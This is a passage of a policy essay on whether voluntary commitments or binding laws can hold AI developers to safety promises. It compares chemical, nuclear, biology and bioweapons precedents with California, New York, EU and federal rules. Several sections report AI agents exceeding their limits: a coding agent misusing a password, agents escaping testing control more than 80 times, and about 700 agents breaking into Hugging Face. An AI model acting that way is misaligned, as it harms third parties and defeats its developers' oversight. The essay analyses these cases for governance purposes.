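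King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and type. Companies in the programme owned about a third of the facilities, and in 1990 they were dirtier than comparable companies outside it. Members then improved more slowly than non-members in one of the study's two main analyses, while the other showed no statistically significant difference. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could probably point to large reductions of their own. But only non-members improved faster after the programme began than they had before.

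The programme did help its members financially. When one chemical company had an accident, the share prices of similar companies used to fall too. These losses became much smaller once Responsible Care began, and King called the programme a success "from a financial perspective" in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. It seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making members' plants any cleaner than their competitors'.

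### Which companies join a voluntary programme?

Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members before the programme has had any effect (selection bias). A company with a poor record may be especially keen to join, because membership makes it look like its cleaner competitors. Suppose the developers whose coding agents caused the most incidents were the first to sign a safety pledge. Signatories would still have more incidents than other developers, even if the pledge had prevented a few. The bias can also make a programme look better than it is, if careful companies join because they already meet its requirements.

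King and Lenox's second analysis reduced this problem by allowing for lasting differences between companies. But it could then detect an effect only at the few companies that joined or left during the study. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore fairly weak evidence that the programme had no effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed selection more directly by looking for something that would push a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. That pressure would not by itself reduce pollution in Louisiana, so any change there should come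 from the programme.

The data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Plants in the programme produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of that decline. The method would give the wrong estimate if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana. But the resulting reduction would then be wrongly attributed to the programme, so the true increase from membership would be larger than 15.9%.

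A promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution if, as King and Lenox had suggested, joining a voluntary program relieves a company of pressure from regulators and campaigners, so that its managers make less effort.

### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

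The raw figures suggest the opposite. Plants in the programme had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, and other plants had 1.12. In their slides on *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain how they corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join. The Clean Air Act already required some firms to cut certain air pollutants. These firms could join cheaply because they already had to do much of what the programme's pollution code required. The equipment that removes these pollutants has little to do with whether a worker falls or a tank explodes, so they could use the legal requirement to separate the effect of membership from a company's reasons for joining.

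The 69% figure is uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the study included just 304 accidents. The slides also contain two estimates that can't both be right. Without the programme, members would supposedly have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.7 of the kinds most closely related to the safety codes, which are a subset of the total. A simpler method, which compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but the studies don't establish how many.

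Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the programme worked better on accidents than on pollution because companies had more to gain from preventing accidents. An accident leads to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and workers have their own reasons to want a safe plant. Reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment and may earn the company nothing. If AI developers behave similarly, they would do more to stop a coding agent from wrecking their customers' databases than to prevent harm to strangers. They would be least reliable at keeping a promise to hold back a profitable model.

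### What changed after outside certification?

Critics had long complained that nobody independent checked the companies. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. About one facility in ten answered all nine, according to figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The association introduced peer review in 1996, but when the group repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter were willing and able to share the required information.

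The association then made outside certification compulsory. From 2005, accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and every member had to pass by the end of 2007. Two studies compared how members' and non-members' records changed after 2005, so that industry-wide trends would cancel out. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

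The most likely reason the audits did not make up for a weak promise is what the auditors checked. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, a company had to show it had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and reviewing the results. The certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. The audits that the White House Accord requires could have the same weakness.

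The timing may also have hidden some of the benefit. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988. Non-members therefore had to do most of the same things by law, so certification could add less.

Responsible Care is probably the closest of the four cases to the promises AI companies have made. In both, companies with a shared reputation set most of their own targets, report on themselves and face no fixed penalty. The main difference is that a law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care. Researchers eventually used those reports to show that the program had not reduced pollution. AI companies' promises are harder to judge without similar data.

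### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By December, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to inspect one another. They acted largely out of self-interest, because a second accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's classic account of what followed, presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

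After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether oil companies should copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and described how its inspections worked. At the time, INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so its inspectors knew at least as much as the people they were inspecting.

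INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

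The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged highly rated sites less. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might have lost its coverage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant, stood behind this system. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO kept its grades from the public but told the regulator about serious problems at particular plants. The best-known case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from 1984, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing, and the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant,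 and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

American nuclear plants became much safer in INPO's first three decades. Emergency shutdowns, for example, fell significantly. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so poor performers couldn't avoid oversight by staying out, but researchers had no non-members to compare with members. The regulator and the utilities were also learning from Three Mile Island during this period. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether an institute funded by the industry can be impartial.

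INPO kept its grades secret, whereas most proposals for checking AI developers emphasise publication. INPO didn't need publicity because the people who saw the grades could act on them. Other chief executives could send help or apply pressure, and the insurer could raise premiums. A public evaluation of an AI company may reach far more people, but they can't do much about it.

AI developers would also find the utilities' approach hard to copy. The utilities used similar technology and competed little, so lending an engineer to another plant gave away few secrets. An AI company that let a rival's staff inspect its newest model would reveal its main commercial advantage. The oil spill inquiry raised the same objection about drilling companies.

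*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. In an interview published as *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that new companies understandably wanted to protect their designs, and that INPO was drafting confidentiality agreements so that it could talk to them. Meanwhile, the regulator plans fewer inspections of existing plants, which its chair has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That is risky because the threat of a strict regulator may help keep that culture strong.

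### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking biologists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether such bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

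Following the letter was voluntary, and only other scientists were in a position to notice a breach. No breach is known. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it.

Several things made the promise easy to keep. Few laboratories had the skills and materials for the work, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Berg and his colleagues gave up the same experiments they asked others to give up. The request was narrow enough that biologists could continue nearly all their other work, and the wait would probably be short because a meeting was already planned. Many scientists also feared that politicians would impose stricter rules if scientists did nothing.

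University scientists also had little to gain from cheating in secret, because they earn credit by publishing, and a paper describing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a model without ever revealing how or when it was trained.

The Asilomar meeting replaced the pause with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the participants advised against a few experiments altogether. Frontier safety frameworks similarly call for stricter precautions as the risk increases.

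In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned the voluntary recommendations into detailed guidelines for the work it paid for, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without the required approval, and he lost some of his federal funding as a result. The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money. The agency relaxed them in the following years as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

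Asilomar is encouraging for AI mainly as a precedent for short pauses. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were also short and partial. A pause of several years would be a much bigger request. Most leading AI researchers work for companies, and Berg himself wrote in 2008 that agreement would be harder in a field where many did. He noted that most of the scientists involved in the 1970s had worked at public institutions.

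### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty, so unlike the other three schemes, it binds its members under international law. Any state can join, and nearly all have. It took effect in 1975 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. But it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

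The Soviet Union, one of those five, helped negotiate the treaty but broke it from the start. It employed tens of thousands of people to turn diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons, and hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it.

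Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. The breach had stayed at least partly hidden for well over a decade, and such slow discovery made cheating hard to deter, as in the repeated game between two developers. Former Soviet officials have said that many of them assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969. A promise that nobody can check can fail even when one side keeps it, because the other side doesn't believe it.

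Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention have probably kept it, but many of them never wanted biological weapons and gave up nothing by joining. Because of this selection effect, a long list of members is poor evidence of how much a promise restrains anyone. Members spent several years negotiating a system of inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. AI companies give similar reasons for limiting what evaluators may see and publish.

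The comparison with AI is strongest on how easily violations can be hidden. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and a computing cluster looks the same from outside whether a company is training a permitted model or a forbidden one. But an AI company has far less power over its staff than the Soviet state had. An employee can resign and tell a journalist about a broken promise, and would risk a lawsuit or their career by doing so, whereas Pasechnik had to flee his country.

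### The conditions that recur

| | Who checked | What a breach could cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | The companies themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2000 | Probably fewer accidents, but no reduction in pollution compared with non-members |
| INPO | Inspectors, many of them from other utilities | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums, the regulator's attention | Much better safety, though nobody can isolate INPO's share |
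| DNA pause | Other scientists | Reputation, and later research grants | No known breach |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No permanent body | A complaint that a permanent member could veto | A large secret programme lasting many years |

In the two cases that went best, experts who could recognise a breach had a good chance of discovering it. INPO's inspectors spent weeks examining each plant, and biologists read one another's papers. The chemical industry's auditors also had access, but they checked whether companies had procedures. Access therefore seems to help only if the promise is specific enough for a checker to tell whether someone has broken it.

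Somebody also had to be able to act on the discovery. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports King's view that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. A regulator and an insurer backed INPO. The biologists managed without either at first, but only briefly, over a few experiments, and with little money at stake. None of the four cases shows competitors keeping an expensive promise for years without outside pressure.

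A shared reputation helped start three of the schemes but did not guarantee that they would work. Nuclear utilities could protect their reputation only by avoiding accidents, because the public would certainly hear about another meltdown. Chemical companies could protect theirs partly by belonging to a programme, since few people could tell whether a member's emissions were falling. A serious AI incident might become as widely known as a meltdown, but a safety test that a company quietly skipped would more likely go unnoticed, as emissions did.

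Who writes the standard also matters. Oil executives told the inquiry into the Gulf spill that safety standards from their trade association, which was also the industry's main lobbyist, had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to write standards together, and they will also be tempted to set them low.

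## What changes when a government can enforce the rules?

American nuclear utilities inspected one another while a federal agency had the power to close their plants. AI developers now answer to some governments too, though few officials have comparable power over them. For a system that is not ready for release, a law can change who sets the standard, who can demand information, who can stop a training run or a release, what the penalty is for a breach, and whether the rules cover companies that signed no commitments. The American laws written specifically for frontier AI cover such companies, but they let developers set most of the standard and don't require anyone's approval for a release.

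### Laws that hold a company to its own policy

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects the weights of unreleased models and governs internal use, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The company must then follow its framework. If the coding agent's developer writes in its framework that a monitor will watch every task the agent does inside the company, but then switches the monitor off to save computing power, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

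Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, and the assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may therefore learn that a model is risky to use internally without outside researchers finding out. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

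Legislators softened the bill before they passed it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Other amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which could leave some outside evaluators unprotected, and limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A developer may therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's database without injuring anyone.

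New York modelled the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on California's law, so its framework duty also extends to internal use. The revenue threshold is the same too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

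The main difference is that New York will have a regulator. According to Davis Polk, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce parts of it, and the attorney general will enforce others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. New York could therefore tighten some requirements without a new law, which California would probably need.

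### Changing the policy before breaking it

A company can get around a law that holds it to its own policy by weakening the policy first. Suppose the developer's framework allows the coding agent to misuse a password in no more than one task in 30,000, and the agent fails the test. If the developer releases the agent anyway, it breaks California's law. If it first relaxes the limit to one in 1,000, it can lawfully release the agent without convincing any official that the change is justified, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

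The duty to explain is still useful, because Zhu found that companies have often left changes out of their own accounts or described them vaguely. A developer that misleads the public about how it follows its framework now also risks a penalty. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since the attorney general can enforce whatever they put in the framework. OpenAI kept its stricter practices out of the framework it wrote for regulators. That would fit an effort to limit its legal exposure, though it may have just wanted a shorter legal document.

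### The European Union's code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act applies to companies regardless of what they have promised. Since 2 August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A company that refuses to sign the code of practice has the same duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

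The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the European market before the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

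The two laws might have different effects on a company that has $10 billion in annual revenue and would lose $50 million by holding back a model for three weeks. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so waiting would cost the company more than releasing the model even if it were certain to pay the full penalty. The European maximum would be $300 million, so waiting would be cheaper if the chance of a full fine were above one in six. A regulator is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence, so the power to take a model off the market probably matters more than the fine.

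The code would also have helped with late disclosure, as in the Australian Medicare case. It requires signatories to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days. European rules would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, but a regulator that had received such a report could at least have asked whether anyone had.

The Act is weaker on internal use, because its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. Signatories to the code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A company that hasn't signed could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model used only by its own engineers in San Francisco, and nobody will know whether that argument works until a regulator or court rules on it.

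### When a broken promise misleads customers

The coding agent can do a lot of damage without coming near the thresholds in these laws. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Consumer-protection law has no such threshold, and it can make a company's voluntary promise enforceable.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promises an engineer will review every action its agent takes, and then stops the reviews, may be deceiving customers who relied on the promise. The agency has used this reasoning for years against companies that broke their privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises and obtained an order against it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion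 for violating that order.

That was a large penalty, but it took eight years and a second offence, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for deceiving people the first time. The wording of the promise also matters, because a court can decide whether an engineer reviewed every action but can't do much with a statement that a company takes safety seriously. A company can also protect itself from a claim of deception by promising nothing.

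The FTC is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers broke the law, probably including through harm from rogue AI systems, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times article syndicated in The Indian Express at the end of September 2026. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In October, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An embedded evaluator has to negotiate for such documents, but the FTC can go to court if a company ignores a subpoena.

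It is less clear how hard the agency will press. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which, in Engadget's view, was aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulation. Ferguson has nevertheless suggested that companies should be liable for harm their products cause, and argued that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone told it to. Nobody told the coding agent to use the password, so the comparison doesn't quite fit, but it suggests that he won't accept a developer blaming its model.

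### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). About 700 agents allegedly took part in the break-in over two and a half days.

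IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. One, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges among other things that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing. The other alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. The nuisance claim matters more for voluntary commitments because it doesn't depend on OpenAI having promised anything. If it succeeds, a developer could not avoid liability by publishing less.

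OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures show that other labs had similar incidents, but that isn't much of a defence if the testing was careless everywhere. A better argument might be that thorough tests of hacking ability need a model that rarely refuses. The state could accept this and still say that OpenAI should have built a sandbox that contained the model.

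California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each incident as one violation, 80 incidents would cost a defendant only $200,000, but it could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. The orders could matter much more than the fines, since a judge could require better containment before OpenAI runs such tests again.

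The suit has already produced some information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company gave the public a much smaller number. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke any law.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

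The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had helped persuade her to support that draft, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The version they introduced in July would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In November Trahan revised the bill to preserve stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The revised bill still sets no binding federal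 safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas developers can usually release a model unless somebody stops them. If the Act covered the coding agent, its developer would have to persuade the regulator that the agent was ready, and late evidence would delay the release.

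The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before internal or external deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, such as the Hugging Face break-in. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also require companies to limit how fast their models improve and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

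Anthropic has privately offered legislators a narrower draft. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Requiring a judge protects companies from arbitrary orders, which is reasonable to want after the events of 2026. But it is hard to show that a model still in testing poses an "imminent" risk, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall below the threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

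None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Any that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

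### A standards body like the one for stockbrokers

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, has proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. In July, the Trump administration was considering a watchdog on the same model, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

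FINRA is a private organisation funded largely by the firms it oversees, but its power comes from federal law. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. FINRA can demand a member's records, fine the firm or expel it, and an expelled firm can't carry on as an ordinary broker.

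A similar body for AI could write a common test for coding agents, pay enough to hire people who understand them, and revise the test faster than Congress could. But to hold back an unready agent, it would need a law barring non-members from releasing advanced models. Without that law, expulsion would harm a developer little more than it would have harmed a member of the chemical industry's association.

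The industry's small size would also be a problem. FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can expel one without much effect on the rest. An AI body might depend on a handful of developers for most of its budget and expertise, and would find it hard to expel any of them. A government agency would also need the power to reject the body's rules. Otherwise, the members could settle on a standard that all of them already met.

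### The rules compared

| Rule | Who sets the standard? | Who can demand information? | Who can stop training or release? | What does a breach cost? | Does it cover companies that signed nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The developer, alone or with others | Nobody | The developer | Reputation, staff and customers | No |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly the developer | The state, through required reports | No approval power | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if large enough |
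| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mostly the developer, under state rules | The state regulator | No approval power | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, if large enough |
| EU AI Act | The law, with details in the code | The AI Office | The Commission, for models on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | Yes, if they supply the EU |
| Consumer-protection law | General law, applied to the company's claims and conduct | The FTC and state attorneys general | A court | Court orders, lost profits and some fines | Yes |
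| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | No binding federal safety standard | A federal regulator | The federal government | Civil or criminal penalties in the July version | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | A federal regulator | The regulator, using outside verifiers | The regulator, by refusing approval | Includes a blocked release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The federal government | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | Includes a blocked release and liability to third parties | Yes |

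The last column contains the best argument for binding rules. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because a careful developer could lose ground to careless ones. A law that applies to all of them removes much of that disadvantage, at least within the country or market it covers. It also doesn't require an agreement between competitors, which might lead to another antitrust suit. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported that Schiff told a technology conference in October there was "too much of a collective action problem" for companies to police themselves. He described the problem as global, which is the main limit on his solution, because an American law can't make a developer in China pause.

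### Are binding rules too rigid?

Critics worry, with some reason, that legislators will write today's idea of a dangerous model into law and be stuck with it. Whether California's law covers a model depends on how many calculations were used to train it, and a developer may find a way to get the same abilities from fewer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that individual models are a poor target for regulation because powerful systems combine several models with other software. The model in the coding agent, for example, would be much less dangerous without the tools that let it change files. Carnegie also argued that regulating uses instead might be even more burdensome, because compliance costs would discourage customers from adopting AI.

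Governments have some ways to keep rules flexible. SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, which avoids technical rigidity but also lets them lower the standard. The EU puts general duties in law and the details in a code that is easier to revise. Official rules can also loosen over time, as the American guidelines on recombinant DNA did when evidence of safety accumulated.

Laws can also be weakened for worse reasons. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the earlier law. Pressure can therefore weaken a binding rule much as it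 can weaken a company's policy, but legislators have to vote on the change in public.

### Do regulators know enough?

Most government offices have no one who could judge whether Astra is safe, and the few people with that skill can earn far more at the companies that build such models. In late 2025, weeks before SB 53 came into force, California's attorney general was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

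Governments can build the expertise to test AI systems when they pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute designed the simulated network that Astra broke into, and its results revealed more about Astra's most dangerous abilities than some of the private tests OpenAI had commissioned. CAISI has agreements to test models from five leading American developers before release. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would also use independent organisations, so the regulator wouldn't need to do every test itself.

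Officials can enforce many useful duties without much technical skill. They can tell whether a company reported an incident within 15 days, or released a model that had failed the company's own test. Judging whether the test was any good is harder, and a regulator with a weak technical staff might approve a bad safety argument and make the model look safer than it is. That risk is a better reason to fund the regulator properly than to leave the judgement to the company selling the model.

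### Do rules protect the biggest companies?

Large developers can afford lawyers and evaluators that a start-up can't. OpenAI called for mandatory pre-release testing in June 2026, on the day Trump issued an order that ruled out compulsory approval. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested that OpenAI had both safety and business motives, because mandatory reviews would favour well-funded companies and might shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. A licensing system such as the one in the MONITOR Act would carry the greatest risk of favouring well-funded companies.

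The existing state laws impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they burden established companies and largely spare start-ups. This leaves a gap, since a small company with wealthy investors could train a dangerous model before earning much revenue. A threshold based on what a model can do would close the gap, but more small developers would then bear the cost of proving that their models fall below it.

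Different rules in every state could also be hard on smaller companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Most of the 131 laws do not address frontier safety, and New York has deliberately brought its frontier safety law closer to California's.

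### Can legislation keep up?

Delay is the best-supported objection. Eleven bills split from Obernolte and Trahan's June draft cleared a House committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until two years after the AI Act became law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. Eighteen months before December 2026, Anthropic's newest model was Claude Opus 4, and the 2026 break-ins were still months away.

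Companies moved much faster in 2026 than any legislature could have. OpenAI announced tighter controls on Astra a day after deciding it might be Critical. But a regulator that already has its powers doesn't need a new law for each model. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, long before its other provisions took effect. California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, because the state could use existing laws.

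## How would enforcement by security agencies or armed force differ?

A civilian regulator usually publishes its rules and may have to defend its orders in court. Security agencies and armed forces can act sooner and more secretly, but their main job is to protect the state, so they sometimes want a powerful system before its developer thinks it is ready. "Military enforcement" can refer to a military controlling which of its own weapons it fields, a government using security powers against private developers, or a state threatening another state's AI projects.

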